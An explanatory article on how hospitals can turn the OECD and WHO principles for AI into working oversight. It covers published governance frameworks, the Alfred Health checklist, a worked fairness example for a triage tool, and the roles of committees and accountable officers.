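# AI Governance in Health Organisations: From OECD and WHO Principles to Working Oversight

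## What the OECD and WHO principles ask of health organisations

AI governance in a health organisation is the structures, processes and responsibilities through which a hospital, hospital group or other care service decides which artificial intelligence (AI) tools to use and keeps them under review. Two international bodies have published principles to guide it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles for all AI in 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) published principles for AI in health in 2021. Both lists consist of broad values, so a hospital that accepts them still has to work out what they mean for a particular product.

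Suppose a software company offers a hospital a tool that drafts discharge summaries, which family doctors use to learn what happened to a patient on the ward and what should happen next. The tool uses notes in the electronic health record (EHR) to write a draft, which the ward doctor corrects and signs. The hospital's policy requires only that AI be "transparent" and "fair". No one on the staff disagrees with this, but they can't use it to decide whether to approve the tool.

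"Transparent" could mean that the company discloses what data it trained the model on, that the family doctor sees a note that software wrote the first draft, or that the patient learns about the tool before it processes their notes. Different people would be responsible for each of these. "Fair" is harder to put into practice. The drafts might leave out more for patients who spoke through an interpreter, so somebody has to choose which groups to compare, how many summaries to check by hand, and how large a gap would stop the purchase. The policy also does not specify who makes the decision, who reviews a sample of drafts six months later, or who may switch the tool off outside working hours if it begins to invent drug doses.

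### The OECD's five principles

The older of the two lists stands in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities scoped the principles over four meetings, an OECD committee turned their work into a draft, and the organisation's Council adopted it in May 2019. The Council updated the definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the principles themselves in May 2024. There are five:

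1. *Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.* AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities.
2. *Rule of law, human rights and democratic values.* Fairness and privacy belong under this heading, as do non-discrimination and the "capacity for human agency and oversight".
3. *Transparency and explainability.* People should know when they are dealing with AI, receive a plain explanation of an output where that is feasible and useful, and have enough information to challenge an output that harms them.
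4. *Robustness, security and safety.* A system should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire one that risks undue harm.
5. *Accountability.* Those who build or run AI answer for it according to their roles. They keep data and decisions traceable and manage risk at every phase of the system's life.

Several of the parts most useful to a hospital date from the 2024 revision, when the OECD Council added wording on overriding and retiring AI systems, addressed uses outside a system's intended purpose, and expanded the text on traceability and risk management.

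The OECD Recommendation is not binding on hospitals and has no legal force even for governments. It expresses a political commitment, and those who adhere to it are expected to do their best to follow it. *Evolving with innovation*, a later OECD article on the 2024 revision, reports that 47 jurisdictions have endorsed it, including the European Union. The OECD Council also "calls on" all "AI actors" to apply the principles, and its definition of that term includes organisations that deploy or operate AI. The Recommendation therefore applies to a hospital that uses an AI discharge tool, but it contains no penalty for hospitals that ignore the principles.

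The wording is also open to interpretation. Information should be "appropriate to the context", and safeguards should be "consistent with the state of the art". A text that must cover banks and employers as well as hospitals could hardly be more precise, but it does not specify who decides what each phrase requires.

### WHO's six principles for health

WHO wrote its 2021 guidance specifically for health, and it is closer to a hospital's daily work than the OECD principles are. WHO consulted 20 experts, who agreed on the principles by consensus. Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics chaired the group, and an OECD official attended as an observer. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, republished the guidance as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022).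 The six principles are to protect autonomy; to promote human well-being, human safety and the public interest; to ensure transparency, explainability and intelligibility; to foster responsibility and accountability; to ensure inclusiveness and equity; and to promote AI that is responsive and sustainable.

WHO defines an ethical principle as "a statement of a duty or a responsibility", and it assigns some of the duties under these headings to health-care institutions by name. These institutions should regularly publish how they decided to adopt an AI technology, how they will evaluate it, what they use it for and its known limits. Testing should take place under independent oversight in the setting where the tool will be used, and should be broad enough to reveal differences by race, ethnicity, gender and age. Users, funders and developers share a continuing duty to measure performance. If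 a tool proves ineffective or causes dissatisfaction, the institution needs a process for resolving the problem, which may end in withdrawing the tool.

For the hospital with the discharge tool, this implies stating publicly why it bought the tool, comparing the tool's drafts across its own patient groups, and having a way to stop using it.

WHO holds that institutions have a duty to take responsibility for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even where nobody can explain in detail how the algorithm reached its result. To prevent responsibility from being diluted among many parties, WHO's experts suggest a "faultless" or collective model, in which everyone involved in developing and deploying a tool is responsible, whatever their intentions or degree of control. This may help injured patients, who need not prove which party was at fault. It is less helpful for running a ward out of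 hours, when one identifiable person has to be able to act.

WHO's text also leaves other points open. Its experts accept that making an algorithm fully explainable may reduce its accuracy, but they do not say how large a loss a hospital should accept. They want informed consent to cover the use of machine learning in diagnosis, prognosis and treatment plans. A discharge summary records a diagnosis and a plan that have already been decided, so a hospital could reasonably read this duty as covering or not covering summaries written with machine learning.

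Like the OECD's principles, WHO's are not legally binding. WHO offered them for governments, developers and health-care providers to consider in their policies, and the ITU edition is labelled an "informative" publication.

The OECD and WHO principles share six themes: transparency, accountability, fairness, human oversight, privacy and safety. The OECD places human oversight and privacy under human rights, while WHO derives both from the autonomy of patients and clinicians. WHO also goes further on control, saying that humans should remain "in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions". On transparency, the OECD focuses mainly on people who interact with the AI or are harmed by its output. WHO adds outside auditors and the public, who should be able to see why an institution chose to use the tool, so a hospital could meet one body's standard of transparency without meeting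 the other's.

### Kinds of AI, and WHO's guidance on generative models

The OECD and WHO principles apply to all kinds of AI, but what a hospital must do to follow them depends on the kind it uses. Predictive AI produces a risk score or category for a patient or event, such as the chance that someone on a ward will develop sepsis. Staff can compare this output with what later happened. Generative AI, such as the discharge tool, produces text or other content. Two good doctors would write different summaries of the same stay, so staff can't score a draft against a single right answer, and someone has to read it.

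A third group of tools takes actions. The OECD uses the term "agentic AI" for systems of co-ordinated agents that break down tasks, work over extended periods and use external tools, often with less human supervision. An agentic discharge tool might write the letter, book the follow-up appointment and send the prescription to the pharmacy. A doctor's signature at the end is then a weak safeguard, because some of the consequences may already have happened.

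In January 2024, WHO published a second volume under the main title *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, this one on large multi-modal models. These are generative AI models that can accept several types of input, such as text and images, and produce output of a different type. HIFA's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* (2024), a repost of WHO's news release, mentions more than 40 recommendations to governments, technology companies and health-care providers. WHO kept the six principles unchanged and added an account of what can go wrong in each use and who can prevent it.

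The WHO guidance covers five uses: diagnosis and clinical care, use by patients themselves, clerical and administrative work, the education of doctors and nurses, and research, including drug development. Drafting clinical notes after a visit counts as clerical work, for which WHO lists the risks of errors and of answers that vary with the wording of the prompt. WHO lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, under diagnosis and education but not under clerical work. This division seems too neat, because a tired doctor who signs a draft note containing the wrong dose has also shown automation bias, and the family doctor may then prescribe from that note.

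WHO divides responsibility among the *developer*, who trains the general model, the *provider*, who adapts it or builds it into a product, and the *deployer*, who puts the product into use. A hospital is usually the deployer, but one that fine-tunes a model or builds it into its own software is also a provider, and a national health system can be all three. Even if the developer and provider have behaved well, WHO expects risks to appear in use because the models are unpredictable, people apply them in ways nobody anticipated, and their outputs may change over time. This is the best argument in the guidance for oversight inside the hospital, since no certificate issued before purchase can deal with any of these problems.

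According to the OECD policy brief *AI in Health* (2024), it is not yet clear whether the developer, the organisation that bought the tool or the person who used it is liable when a health AI tool causes harm. WHO also expects disagreement over the boundaries of liability, and suggests that governments consider a presumption of causality, strict liability or no-fault compensation funds. A hospital cannot adopt these legislative proposals itself.

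The most recent addition is a September 2026 report with recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers on the ethics review of AI-related health research (WHO, 2026). It matters more to a hospital that tests a tool as a research project than to one that only buys it.

### The OECD's checklist and the question of pace

In the 2024 brief, OECD analysts described the organisation's principles as "a starting point" that needs tools, processes, policies and enforcement. The OECD's *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) attempts to supply these at greater length through its AI in Health Policy Checklist. An expert group with members from 27 countries met six times to develop the checklist. It has four pillars (enablers, guardrails, engagement and trustworthiness), which divide into nine policy categories and 42 questions.

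| Pillar | Policy category | Questions | One of them, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enablers | Better use of health data | 8 | Do activities exist to ensure the integrity of data across organisations? |
| Enablers | Enabling the use of AI | 10 | Is it clear how liability works in care settings? |
| Enablers | Capacity and capability | 3 | Are there actions to develop the workforce, including oversight roles? |
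| Guardrails | Oversight, measurement and monitoring | 6 | Are there actions to measure effectiveness after launch and deal with incidents? |
| Guardrails | Agreed objectives | 5 | Is there an endorsed strategy or action plan? |
| Engagement | Public | 3 | Do programmes educate the public about AI? |
| Engagement | Health providers | 3 | Do programmes help providers adopt AI tools well? |
| Engagement | Industry | 2 | Do frameworks exist for public-private partnerships? |
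| Trustworthiness | Trustworthy AI | 2 | Does an approach exist for managing ethical questions? |

Policymakers can use the 42 questions in the OECD checklist to find gaps in a national or regional system. Half of the questions concern enablers. The OECD describes the checklist as a prompt rather than a prescription. The checklist does not distinguish between types of AI, and the OECD leaves agentic systems as a possible subject for later work. A health ministry could answer yes to nearly every question while a local hospital still did not know who should approve its discharge tool. Some items do apply to hospitals, notably procurement, accountability across a tool's life, and model cards, which are short standard documents that describe a model's purpose, performance and limits.

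The purpose of the checklist is "responsible scale". The OECD paper argues that inaction also has risks, because when each institution builds or buys alone, costs rise and the wealthier hospitals get most of the benefit. It cites a review in which about 75% of the AI tools evaluated in randomised trials had a positive effect. This is some evidence for moving ahead with tested tools, but weak evidence about the rest, because products that reach a randomised trial are unlikely to be typical of what vendors offer.

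A 2026 report from WHO's European office, WHO/Europe, has a different emphasis. Its main conclusion, according to *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*, a notice from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), is that responsible progress should be measured by governance readiness, not speed of deployment. The report came out of a five-week online discussion in late 2025 among researchers, policy-makers and digital health experts from 105 countries. They thought the main obstacle was weakness in the institutions meant to govern AI, more than the technology. They also thought that delays in governance, data, validation, workforce capacity and participation could be riskier than delays in adopting the tools, and that health systems must at times be willing to postpone or reject a tool they cannot govern.

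These are the opinions of people who chose to spend five weeks discussing responsible AI, and academics were the largest group. UNRIC notes that the participants were not a statistically representative sample and that their views are not necessarily WHO's formal position. However, WHO/Europe's leadership has since expressed similar views. In *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*, a July 2026 statement published by UNRIC, WHO/Europe's director wants governance to keep pace with deployment, and wants every country that deploys AI in health to have a strategy, liability standards and workforce training.

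The OECD and WHO/Europe both want more governance, and neither opposes AI. Their positions conflict when a useful tool is ready but the hospital is not. The OECD's reasoning emphasises the patients who miss the benefit if the hospital waits, while the WHO/Europe participants' reasoning emphasises those left without oversight if it proceeds. A hospital can weigh these risks only if a person or group within it has the authority to delay the tool's use.

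### Ethics, regulation, governance and the system hospitals already have

Ethics, regulation and governance are often confused. *Ethics* concerns what people ought to do, for example that a patient should not come to harm because a draft left out an allergy. *Regulation* is binding rules that a public authority can enforce, such as the data protection laws in more than 100 countries and the medical device rules that cover some AI tools. *Governance* is how an organisation makes its decisions and answers for them. WHO uses the word more widely, for laws and international agreements as well as internal codes of practice, but a hospital controls only the internal part.

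The hospital has to decide about the discharge tool however regulators classify it. A lawful tool can still be a poor choice for a particular ward, and regulators can reach different answers about the same product. According to the OECD, AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations, originally counted as high risk in the European Union because their makers trained them on personal health information, and as low risk in the United States because a doctor remains involved.

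AI governance can build on the clinical governance that hospitals already practise, the system by which a health organisation answers for the quality and safety of its care. Committees decide which medicines to stock, managers check staff qualifications, clinicians audit results against a standard, and staff report patient safety events, meaning acts, omissions or failures that harmed a patient or could have done so. Much of what WHO asks for in AI governance has a counterpart in these practices. The fit is imperfect, however, because a supplier can update an AI model overnight, whereas a medicine's composition does not ordinarily change after the committee has approved it.

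The table below pairs the six shared themes with processes that could put them into practice. The pairings are a starting point, and several processes serve more than one principle.

| Principle | What the OECD and WHO want | Process that could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People know when they are dealing with AI; institutions publish why they adopted a tool and what its limits are | A model card from the vendor, notices to patients, and an AI register: a list of the hospital's tools with the purpose, owner, approval and monitoring duties for each |
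| Accountability | Those who deploy a tool answer for it and keep its data and decisions traceable | Review by an AI governance committee, with a named owner for every tool |
| Fairness | Tests show whether performance differs between groups of patients | Local validation: a test on the hospital's own patients and data before staff rely on the tool, with separate results for each group |
| Human oversight | Clinicians can override the tool, and people keep control of medical decisions | A defined point of review in the clinical workflow, with time to check, training on automation bias and authority to reject the output |
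| Privacy | Patients' data stay protected, and consent is informed and valid | A data protection assessment before purchase, and contract terms on what the vendor may do with patient data |
| Safety | The tool works as intended throughout its life, and staff can repair or retire it | A silent trial, in which the tool runs on live data while clinicians do not see its output; then monitoring for performance drift (a change in accuracy over time), incident reporting, and a named person who can switch it off |

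## Turning a principle into a question with an owner

Nobody could decide whether to approve the discharge tool from words such as "fair" and "transparent" alone, because they are abstract and don't specify who should apply them. Principles can also conflict. For example, testing for unfair results requires data on patients' language or ethnicity, which a privacy officer may not want the hospital to collect.

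Abstract wording can also make agreement look firmer than it is. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) compared the OECD's principles with other lists from 2018 and 2019 and found a consensus on what ethical AI should aim for. The paper called this consensus fragile because the lists have gaps and use slightly different terms, and because nobody can guarantee that their writers meant the same thing.

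### Mittelstadt's argument, and a reply from the hospital

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published statements of AI ethics, and many used principles close to the four of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Those principles have influenced medicine, but Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that they work there because of four supporting conditions, all of which AI development lacks.

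Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and professional codes and the law turn this shared aim into a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the other person's interests first. Developers in a private company owe that duty to shareholders. Doctors can also learn what good conduct is from their profession's long history. The American Medical Association's code of 1847 was paternalistic, and the profession later gave more weight to patients' autonomy. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the atrocities of Nazi doctors. Software developers come from many backgrounds and have no comparable history.

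Medicine also has methods for applying its principles, which ethics committees, licensing bodies and professional societies have spent decades turning into rules. Mittelstadt notes that clinicians rarely cite a high-level principle when they make a decision, and instead work within institutional policies and from precedents in similar cases. Finally, medicine has sanctions. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, while a software engineer expelled from a professional society can keep working.

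Mittelstadt thinks that without these supports, agreement on principles hides disagreement about what to do. Fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts", which means people sincerely hold different views of them for good reasons. The differences appear only when someone tries to apply the word. Wide support for a principle therefore does not carry over to the rules that people derive from it. Each step from principle to norm to specific requirement involves a new choice of values and needs its own justification. A hospital board that has endorsed "fairness" has not yet endorsed any particular test of it.

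A hospital could reply that all this concerns developers, whereas hospitals are part of medicine. Its doctors already have duties to patients and can lose their licences, and its clinical governance already turns principles into policies. Mittelstadt considers a related objection, that hospitals also face financial pressure and private firms develop many new therapies. He answers that strict regulation stops medical institutions from sacrificing patients' welfare to profit. If he is right, the hospital's reply is stronger, because the same protections apply to the tools it uses.

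The reply is about half right. Professional duties and sanctions apply to the doctor who uses the tool, but the vendor, who built it and can change it, is bound only by contracts and whatever law covers the product. (Mittelstadt wrote before the European Union passed its AI Act, which regulates developers but does not give them a doctor's duty to the individual patient.) Hospitals also have little history with AI, so a committee will find few precedents for how large a difference between patient groups to tolerate.

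Clinical governance supplies methods, but they cover some areas better than others. *AI healthcare governance framework*, a supplement to a study at Alfred Health in Melbourne, lists three common gaps in what hospitals already do: assessing bias and fairness, informing patients and obtaining their consent, and monitoring a tool after launch. A hospital's existing committees probably handle cybersecurity and contracts well enough but have nobody responsible for fairness.

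Agyei (2026), of Komfo Anokye Teaching Hospital in Ghana, calls this kind of gap an "accountability vacuum" in *Beyond the algorithm*. The term means that nobody has clearly divided up the work of buying, validating, monitoring and correcting clinical AI, or that the division exists only on paper, even where laws apply. Agyei's cases include a widely discussed sepsis model and an algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients because it used costs to estimate risk. The organisations that used these tools presumably had ordinary clinical governance, but it was not enough.

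Research on codes of conduct supports this. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Little of this evidence comes from hospitals, so it is suggestive at best, but it gives a hospital no reason to expect much from a policy that only lists principles.

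### Two reviews of the published frameworks

A governance framework is supposed to close this gap by setting out who does what, and when. Sam Freeman and colleagues, of Macquarie University and Alfred Health, surveyed such frameworks in *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations*, a scoping review (one that maps what exists on a topic). They searched three research databases in April 2024 and again in March 2025, and found 77 frameworks relevant to acute care. They checked each for four components: guiding principles, a method of assessing tools, coverage of the stages of a tool's life, and an oversight mechanism such as a committee. Ten frameworks (13%) had all four. Oversight was the rarest component. Only 15 frameworks included it, so the other 62 gave a hospital no body to make the decisions. Nobody had evaluated whether any of the 77 made the use of AI safer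 or more responsible.

For *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) searched eight databases and the websites of bodies such as WHO and the OECD, up to March 2026. They kept 19 frameworks out of 10,175 records and identified six processes that recur in them.

| Process | Frameworks, of 19 | A detail from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the need or problem | 14 (74%) | None of the 14 includes a tool for assessing the need |
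| Data governance | 17 (89%) | Only 6 frameworks deal with the quality of the data |
| Risk assessment and management | 17 (89%) | Frameworks call for checks both before and after launch |
| Validation or evaluation | 18 (95%) | 3 recommend a silent trial |
| Maintenance and monitoring | 16 (84%) | Only 2 of the 8 written for single organisations include equity of care |
| Integration into clinical work | 9 (47%) | None of the 3 international frameworks covers it |

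The last column shows that the percentages are less encouraging than they look. A framework counts as covering a process if it calls for that process, whether or not it explains how to carry it out.

Alami and colleagues also scored each framework from 1 to 7 on five aspects of quality, using a modified version of a published appraisal tool. Fourteen of the 19 scored 3 or lower on methods, which means that they did not properly describe how the evidence was reviewed or how the contents were agreed. Seventeen scored 3 or lower on implementability, which covers matters such as cost, barriers and the resources a user would need, and eight of those got the lowest possible score. WHO's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models had the highest overall score, 77%, but scored 2 for implementability. The highest implementability score, a 6, went to a 2022 framework by Liao and colleagues that scored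 only 2 on methods. These scores measure what the documents contain, not how well the frameworks worked in use.

In their review, Alami and colleagues wanted to summarise the roles and responsibilities in the 19 frameworks but found it unfeasible, because the lists of people varied so much and so many duties were shared. One framework calls for decision-makers, technologists, health professionals and academics to work together throughout a tool's life. That is hard to disagree with, but no one could tell from it who is responsible for a given task.

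Alami and colleagues counted 19 frameworks and Freeman and colleagues counted 77, though both teams were looking for much the same thing. Their inclusion rules probably explain the gap; timing does not, since the smaller count comes from the later search. Alami and colleagues accepted a document only if its authors had explicitly labelled it as AI governance for health systems, and they excluded viewpoints, commentaries, essays and conference papers. Freeman and colleagues kept to acute care, but their 77 evidently include many documents that cover only part of governance. The labelling rule may also explain why all 19 of Alami's frameworks stress the role of multidisciplinary bodies while four-fifths of Freeman's lack any oversight mechanism, since people who call their work "governance" are more likely to have thought about committees. Freeman's figures are the better guide to what a hospital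 will find when it looks for guidance, because it will come across the broader pool.

Neither review offers evidence that following a framework helps patients. The Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, an evidence summary from the New South Wales health system, describes its governance suggestions as "best bets" from experts and governing bodies, a label that would fit most of this literature.

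### How Alfred Health maps principles to questions

Freeman's team carried out its review to prepare for developing its own framework at Alfred Health, a public health service with three hospital campuses in Melbourne and a catchment of more than 770,000 people. Alfred Health already had AI projects, and committees for patient safety and digital health, but no standard way of governing AI. *Developing an AI Governance Framework for Safe and Responsible AI* (Freeman, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the four stages planned for the work.

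The team began with the scoping review and an analysis of Alfred Health's internal policies, to avoid duplicating what already existed. They then interviewed staff, from board members to clinicians and lawyers, and outside experts in AI governance. They planned 50 to 60 interviews and considered the stage complete at 43. They used this material to draft the framework, then compared it with the organisation's existing processes for clinical governance, risk and quality improvement. Finally, they tested the draft. Staff discussed it in scenario-based workshops, and others applied it to real tools while thinking aloud, which lets researchers hear where a question confuses people. *Governance of AI applications in health service organisations*, a page from Digital Health CRC, one of the project's funders, lists three kinds of tool used in the tests: clinical imaging, infectious disease surveillance,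 and assessment of whether patients are eligible for hospital care at home.

*BMJ Digital Health and AI* published the study in September 2026. *From principles to practice* (2026), Patient Safety Learning's notice of the article, reports that the study responds to earlier frameworks, which focused on high-level ethics and left health organisations struggling to put them into practice.

The framework offers three committee models for hospitals with different levels of digital capacity, along with gating questions, an AI register and suggested review intervals. Its main parts are a review checklist, which the team proposing a tool completes in answers of up to 250 words, and a method for linking that checklist to principles. Of the framework's 30 principles, 16 are ethical, such as fairness, consent and dignity, and 14 concern governance, such as monitoring, staff training and fit with existing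 workflows.

A hospital begins by comparing its own policies and codes with the 30. For each principle it then decides whether the checklist covers it fully, covers it partly or misses it. Where a principle is missing, staff write a new question. Where an existing process already deals with it, they link the question to that process or delete it, so that nobody answers the same thing twice. By the end, every principle should have at least one measurable question, and every question should have a reviewer or a process attached. The hospital repeats the exercise regularly, perhaps once a year, to add new principles and retire questions that no one needs. The template that comes with the framework includes these examples:

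| Principle | Does an existing process cover it? | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | Yes, the IT security policy | May leave it to the cybersecurity team |
| Clinical safety and effectiveness | Yes, the clinical governance committee | Relies on that committee and uses the checklist to confirm |
| Informed consent | Partly, through the ethics committee | Keeps the question and refers to the ethics committee's review |
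| Equity and fairness | No | Keeps the question and flags it for ethics review |
| Cultural safety | No | Writes specific guidance for reviewers |

The middle column is the useful part of this method because it makes a hospital separate the principles that its clinical governance already puts into practice from those that it only endorses on paper. The template needs some work before use because its question numbers do not match those in the checklist.

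The checklist also suits predictive tools better than generative ones such as the discharge tool. Its instructions describe a form for evaluating "a predictive model solution", and its performance questions call for figures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that a tool detects. The discharge tool has no such figure. *From principles to practice* (Ko, 2026), an essay from Taiwan with the same main title as the Melbourne study, lists controls for the two kinds of AI separately. Those for predictive AI include the choice of alert threshold, performance drift and the burden of alerts on staff. Those for generative AI include the limits of the task, whether a reader can trace each statement to its source, and restrictions on what the software may write back into the record. A hospital reviewing the discharge tool would have to add its own questions about generative controls like these.

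The Melbourne study gives good reason to think that hospital staff can use the framework, but it does not yet show that using it leads to better decisions. *From Principles to Practice*, the preprint version of the study, reports that the workshops and test tools demonstrated the checklist's usability, its relevance and its capacity to identify risks and guide decisions. However, the people making those judgements belonged to an organisation that had helped to fund and write the framework. The team did not plan to compare the results with reviews done without the checklist, or to measure what happened to patients. Alfred Health is also a large organisation with established digital governance, and a small rural hospital might find the same form unmanageable. Macquarie University's *An actionable AI governance framework for healthcare* describes further work with Northern Sydney Local Health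 District, which should give some idea of how well the framework works elsewhere.

### Fairness, from principle to decision

The framework illustrates the process with a hypothetical tool that predicts emergency department triage, or how urgently each new arrival needs care. The review co-ordinator notices that nobody has tested the tool for fairness and obtains outside advice. The recommendation is then either to proceed with safeguards or to defer. The example does not explain how a hospital would choose between the two. Some invented numbers help to show what that choice requires.

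The framework's principle, taken from Australia's national AI ethics principles, is that AI should be inclusive and accessible and should not result in unfair discrimination. In the mapping exercise, the hospital finds that no existing committee looks at this, so the question stays on the checklist.

Several items relate to it. The project team describes the data behind the tool, including any missing populations (item 3.9), and who might benefit or lose out (item 4.5). Under item 6.2, the most direct, the team explains how it tested, or plans to test, whether the tool performs differently for different groups, and how many patients were in each. The words "plans to test" are a weakness because a team could answer in full without having tested anything. A hospital that wants results before approval has to change that wording.

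The hospital also has to choose what "performs differently" means. Suppose the tool catches 90% of urgent cases and wrongly flags 10% of the rest in two groups of patients, but 20% of the first group are urgent cases and only 10% of the second. A flag is then correct 69% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second. A nurse could reasonably call the tool less reliable for the second group, while the vendor could reasonably say that it treats both alike. This disagreement is an example of Mittelstadt's contested concept, and more data will not resolve it. Somebody must decide which kind of error matters more. In triage a missed emergency usually does more harm than an unnecessary early examination, so the hospital settles on this question: of the patients who turned out to need urgent care, did the tool flag the same share of those who used an interpreter as of those who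 did not?

To gather evidence, the data team runs the tool on last year's records. The tool flags 900 of 1,000 urgent patients who needed no interpreter (90%) and 48 of 60 who needed one (80%).

The framework's role matrix assigns "equity and bias risk" to ethics and data science reviewers, who can consult representatives of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and of other cultural and language communities. It suggests involving them when the tool "targets priority or vulnerable populations". This seems too narrow, because a triage tool targets every patient who arrives and can still work worse for some of them. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, places ownership at a higher level, assigning specific decisions to specific leadership functions, and supplies an equity audit to use before purchase. The two approaches complement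 each other because a data scientist can measure a gap but usually lacks the authority to halt a contract. The scoping review *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* reports that governance with clear responsibilities, assessment criteria and escalation routes is still not widely established.

Under item 4.6, the project team must justify the tool's decision thresholds and state how accurate the tool must be for clinical use. The framework sets no limit on differences between groups, so the hospital needs to set its own. Suppose it allows a gap of five percentage points. It should fix this number before anyone sees the results, or people will be tempted to choose one that the tool can meet. The measured gap is ten points, so the tool appears to fail.

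With only 60 patients in the smaller group, though, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 22 points. The tool therefore fails if the vendor must show that the gap is under five points, but passes on the same data if reviewers must show that it is over five. The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold, and a policy that sets only the threshold leaves the burden of proof undecided. To estimate the tool's performance in the interpreter group to within about five points, the hospital would need roughly 250 urgent patients from that group, which might take four years to collect at the current rate.

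The committee can now make a recommendation that someone could act on. It might defer the purchase and look for data from other hospitals, or approve the tool on condition that, until the numbers improve, nurses triage patients who need an interpreter in the usual way, without seeing the score. Under the framework, each hospital must identify the body with final authority to approve a tool. That body signs the decision, and the committee records the reasons and conditions.

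### When two principles clash

The conditional approval can be criticised from both sides. If the tool gets urgent patients seen sooner, patients who need an interpreter lose that benefit, and their advocates may say the hospital has set up a second-class service in the name of fairness. Deferring the tool altogether would treat everyone alike, but some patients would then wait longer than necessary.

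Collecting more data creates a different conflict, between fairness and privacy. To find those 250 patients, the hospital must link patients' language to their clinical records and perhaps share the results with other hospitals. In a small language community, a few details could identify someone. The data scientist reviewing fairness wants the link and the privacy officer does not. Both have answered their own part of the checklist correctly, but it has no item for resolving a conflict between their answers.

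Adding a ranking of principles would not have fixed this. Mittelstadt points out that no ranking is universally accepted and that some conflicts between principles are true dilemmas. Even within a single principle, the right action can be unclear. Removing race or ancestry from a model and keeping it can each be defended as fair, depending on what the model predicts and what staff do with the result, so a hospital needs criteria for deciding, such as those Runquist supplies.

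A checklist also depends on the effort people put into it. Mittelstadt reports that professionals often treat codes as lists of boxes to tick, without thinking about their purpose. This could happen with the Melbourne checklist, because the people who want the tool write the answers. The process partly guards against this by having reviewers send back vague answers and requiring the project team to declare conflicts of interest.

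A hospital can at least decide in advance who settles real conflicts between principles. If ethics and privacy reviewers disagree about the triage tool, the chief medical officer or a board committee could decide by a set deadline and explain in writing which principle they overrode and why. The next committee to face a similar problem could then compare its case with this one, as Mittelstadt describes clinicians doing. It could decide differently, but it would have to explain what had changed.

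## Committees, roles and accountability

A chief medical officer can settle a dispute between ethics and privacy reviewers only if the hospital has given that officer the authority. Other decisions about AI also depend on authority. Somebody proposes a tool, somebody else reviews it, a person or body decides whether to use it, and the tool then needs an owner for as long as it runs.

### Who proposes, reviews, decides and owns

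*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper that draws on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, describes one way to divide this work. A *deployment team* proposes an AI tool and puts it into use. Its members include a business owner, who knows the clinical work that the tool will affect, and a technology owner, who knows the tool. A hospital that buys from a vendor still needs a technology owner on its own staff, and some health systems give this job to someone in IT. A separate *governance team* reviews the proposal, can ask for more evidence or changes to the risk management plan, and reports to the hospital's overall governance body.

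For the discharge tool, the deployment team might be a ward consultant and an IT analyst. They would submit their test results, a monitoring plan, and a procedure for writing summaries when the tool is offline. A pharmacist, a data scientist and a privacy officer could form the governance team.

Joyce and colleagues also distinguish being responsible for a task from being accountable for the result. Responsible people put safeguards in place, review monitoring results and manage software updates. The accountable person makes the final decisions about safety and answers for them. Suppose an analyst responsible for checking 50 drafts a month finds and reports invented drug doses, but the tool stays on. The analyst has done the task properly, and whoever had the authority to switch the tool off is accountable for the failure. Several people can share a task, but if they share accountability,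 each may assume that another will act.

A hospital's AI committee can either advise executives, who may reject its recommendation, or itself approve or refuse each tool. Executives control money and staff, but they may be reluctant to refuse a product they have already announced. A committee with the power to decide is harder to overrule, but it may have no budget for the monitoring it demands. Either arrangement can work if everyone knows which one the hospital has chosen.

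### Three committee models

The three committee models in Alfred Health's *AI healthcare governance framework* differ in who reviews a tool and who decides on it.

| Model | Organisation it suits | Who reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated committee | Established infrastructure, experienced staff, stable funding | A standalone AI governance committee, with specialist advisers and an operations group for daily work | The committee endorses tools and reports to an executive or board committee |
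| Existing committee with an added remit | Basic infrastructure and limited or variable capacity | A digital health, innovation, or quality and safety committee, with a lead for each subject | A separate body, such as the clinical governance committee or executive group |
| Oversight spread over existing bodies | Tight limits on infrastructure, staff and money | Departments such as IT and legal sign off their own parts, and one officer or team co-ordinates | Not specified |

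The framework's example of how the dedicated committee works uses a tool much like the discharge tool. The operations group helps the project team complete the checklist, and the committee assesses the answers, consults its advisers and issues a recommendation. However, the framework elsewhere makes the same committee responsible for "approval". A hospital that copies this model has to decide whether its committee only advises or also approves tools.

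The existing-committee model separates review from decision more clearly. The committee collects comments from its clinical, technical and legal leads and writes a report, and another body makes the decision. This takes fewer resources than creating a new committee, but the members still have their original work to do, and a quality and safety committee may have no one who can judge a model's performance. The framework notes that the hospital may have to add members.

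If oversight is spread across existing bodies, the co-ordinator sends the discharge tool's privacy questions to the legal department and its technical questions to IT. Each department could approve its own part without anyone asking whether the summaries are good enough to use. Hospitals that divide oversight this way probably have the greatest need to identify a body with final authority to make that judgement, but the framework includes this instruction only under the existing-committee model.

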